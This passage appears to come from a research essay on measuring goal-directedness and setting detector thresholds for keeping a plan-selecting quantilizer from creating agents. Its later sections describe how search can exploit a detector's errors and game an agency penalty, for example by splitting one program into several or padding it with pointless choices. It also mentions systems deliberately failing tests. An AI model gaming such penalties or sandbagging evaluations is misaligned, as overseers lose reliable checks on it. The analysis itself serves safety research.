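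The resulting error rates can be used directly in the decision rule. Suppose a cut-off catches 95 per cent of the reference agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. A flag is then 95 times as probable for an agent as for a non-agent. With one agent per 1,000 systems, that ratio is high enough if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which required a ratio of 10, but not if the two errors are equally bad. Among 100,000 systems, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 agents along with 999 other systems, so only about one flag in twelve would be right.

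To reach a ratio of 999 while still catching 95 per cent of agents, the detector could flag at most about one non-agent in 1,050. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, an experimenter would have to test more than 3,000 non-agents with no false alarms. Testing that many is feasible for small simulated devices but would be laborious for large programs.

Robotics research shows how to set a threshold without examples of dangerous systems. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) models how probable each action of a normal robot is in its situation. An action counts as anomalous if its probability falls below a threshold, set so that only a tolerable share of normal actions falls below it. The researchers warn against flagging a robot for one such action. If 1 per cent of normal actions fall below the threshold, independently of each other, 63 per cent of normal robots will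 produce at least one within 100 actions. The average log-probability over many actions is steadier. If the predictions are independent, this average should follow a roughly Gaussian distribution, so one can calculate how low it must be before it is unlikely to have come from a normal robot.

The same approach would work for an agency score. An experimenter could score a few thousand ordinary devices in one environment and set the cut-off so that only one in a thousand scores above it. The devices and the system being tested would face the same decisions for the same length of time, so their scores could be compared without dividing by the number of steps or by a theoretical maximum. This controls only false alarms, so the experimenter would also need to score known agents to find out how many the cut-off misses.

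No published study appears to have validated a cut-off for any of these scores in this way. Xu and Rivera came closest, by training classifiers on policies of known origin. In the Taxi environment, they trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones. With enough training, the classifiers' loss on held-out policies fell below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A classifier with a loss of 0.2 on every policy would give the correct label a probability of about 0.82. For further tests, they used a group of classifiers and included any with a loss below 0.6, which is only a little better than guessing.

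Xu and Rivera then tried new kinds of policy. They expected policies that searched ahead through possible moves to score as more goal-directed than the ordinary Taxi policies, but the ratings were roughly the same and less confident. They also altered ordinary policies by randomly changing about half of the actions that kept the taxi in place. To their surprise, the classifiers rated the altered policies even more strongly than the originals as products of dense random rewards. Together with the earlier test, in which policies that got stuck in loops scored about the same as intact ones, this suggests that the classifiers learned something about the training set that doesn't carry over to other policies. Xu and Rivera had already mixed search-based policies into half of the training data to try to prevent one such problem, in which the classifiers measure how much training a policy has received.

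They also raise a more basic problem, that good test cases for such a nebulous concept are hard to find. A known training objective isn't necessarily the goal that a system pursues. In one experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*, the language model had two equally short routes to its goal, one of which passed a useless key. It picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key. If the experimenter's label is "wants to reach the goal square", a detector that also finds an interest in keys is marked wrong, even though its finding is correct.

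The non-agents in the reference set also need to be chosen carefully. Everitt and colleagues used the number of measurements a language model chose to take as one sign of persistence, because each further measurement helps less than the last. They point out that a model can also get stuck in a loop and repeat the same output, and that the count doesn't distinguish this from deliberate effort. Testing the score on a reference set with no looping programs would not reveal this problem.

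Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, could fairly object that a reference set only changes where the observer makes choices. But it does let other people see those choices. Two laboratories that disagree about the meaning of agency can still agree on how often a given cut-off misclassifies a reflex table as a planner.

### Scoring what nobody has built yet

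All this assumes the system already exists and has done something. A designer who wants a quantilizer to avoid creating agents has a harder problem, because the quantilizer has to score what a plan would create before anyone carries out the plan. It has no record of behaviour to score, so it has to simulate one.

A few sample spreadsheets may be enough to test a spreadsheet macro. For a program that would act for months among people and other programs, the machine would need to simulate them all, and to compute MEG it would also have to run alternative policies in that simulation. The simulation would have to run long enough to include anything the program goes on to build. Its results may also be misleading. Bellot and colleagues showed that past behaviour can guarantee little about behaviour in changed conditions, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* adds that a system with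 unwanted goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when this serves those goals.

Unlike a flag, a penalty doesn't need a cut-off. The machine can set a full penalty for creating an agent, multiply it by the probability that the plan creates one, and subtract the result. Suppose the full penalty is 100 units. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the triangle's direct route gives a probability of 0.49, so a plan that produced such a system would lose 49 units, and a plan that produced the wasteful triangle would lose 99. Small errors in the score then cause small errors in the amount subtracted. The probability still has to be accurate, so this method still requires reference systems.

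The penalty also changes which plans the machine chooses. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, ten of which create agents, and these ten are the best at the task. The detector has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each of the ten, and the penalty moves every plan it catches to the bottom of the ranking. A machine that always carries out the top plan will create an agent if the detector misses at least one of the ten, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. With 100,000 plans in the same proportions, the probability is over 99 per cent. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 per cent of this ranking would create an agent about 0.5 per cent of the time in both cases.

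The detector is equally accurate throughout this example, but the machine searches harder in some cases, which makes it more likely to find the detector's mistakes. An error rate from a reference set describes plans that nobody has selected for a low score, so it can be far lower than the error rate among the plans the search selects.

The search may also find ways to lower the score without changing what the products achieve. If the penalty applies only to programs that score more than 6.9 nats, a plan can create three programs that make 18 moves each, at 0.37 nats per move, instead of one that makes 54. Each of the three scores 6.6 nats and avoids the penalty, while the single program would have scored about 20. If the penalty uses MEG as a share of its maximum, a program can make ten pointless choices for every real one and cut its share to an eleventh. This can happen without any intent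 to avoid the penalty, as long as such plans rank higher. Chiappetta and Mahari list gaming among the risks of their test, but they mean systems that look more intentional under evaluation than they are in use, whereas a penalty rewards systems for looking less intentional.

A designer can limit the damage by searching less hard, as a quantilizer does. The designer can also leave some environments and scores out of the penalty and use them only to test the plans the search selects. These tests stay informative as long as their results don't influence which plans the machine produces next. If the designer reruns the search until a plan passes, the tests become part of the selection too.
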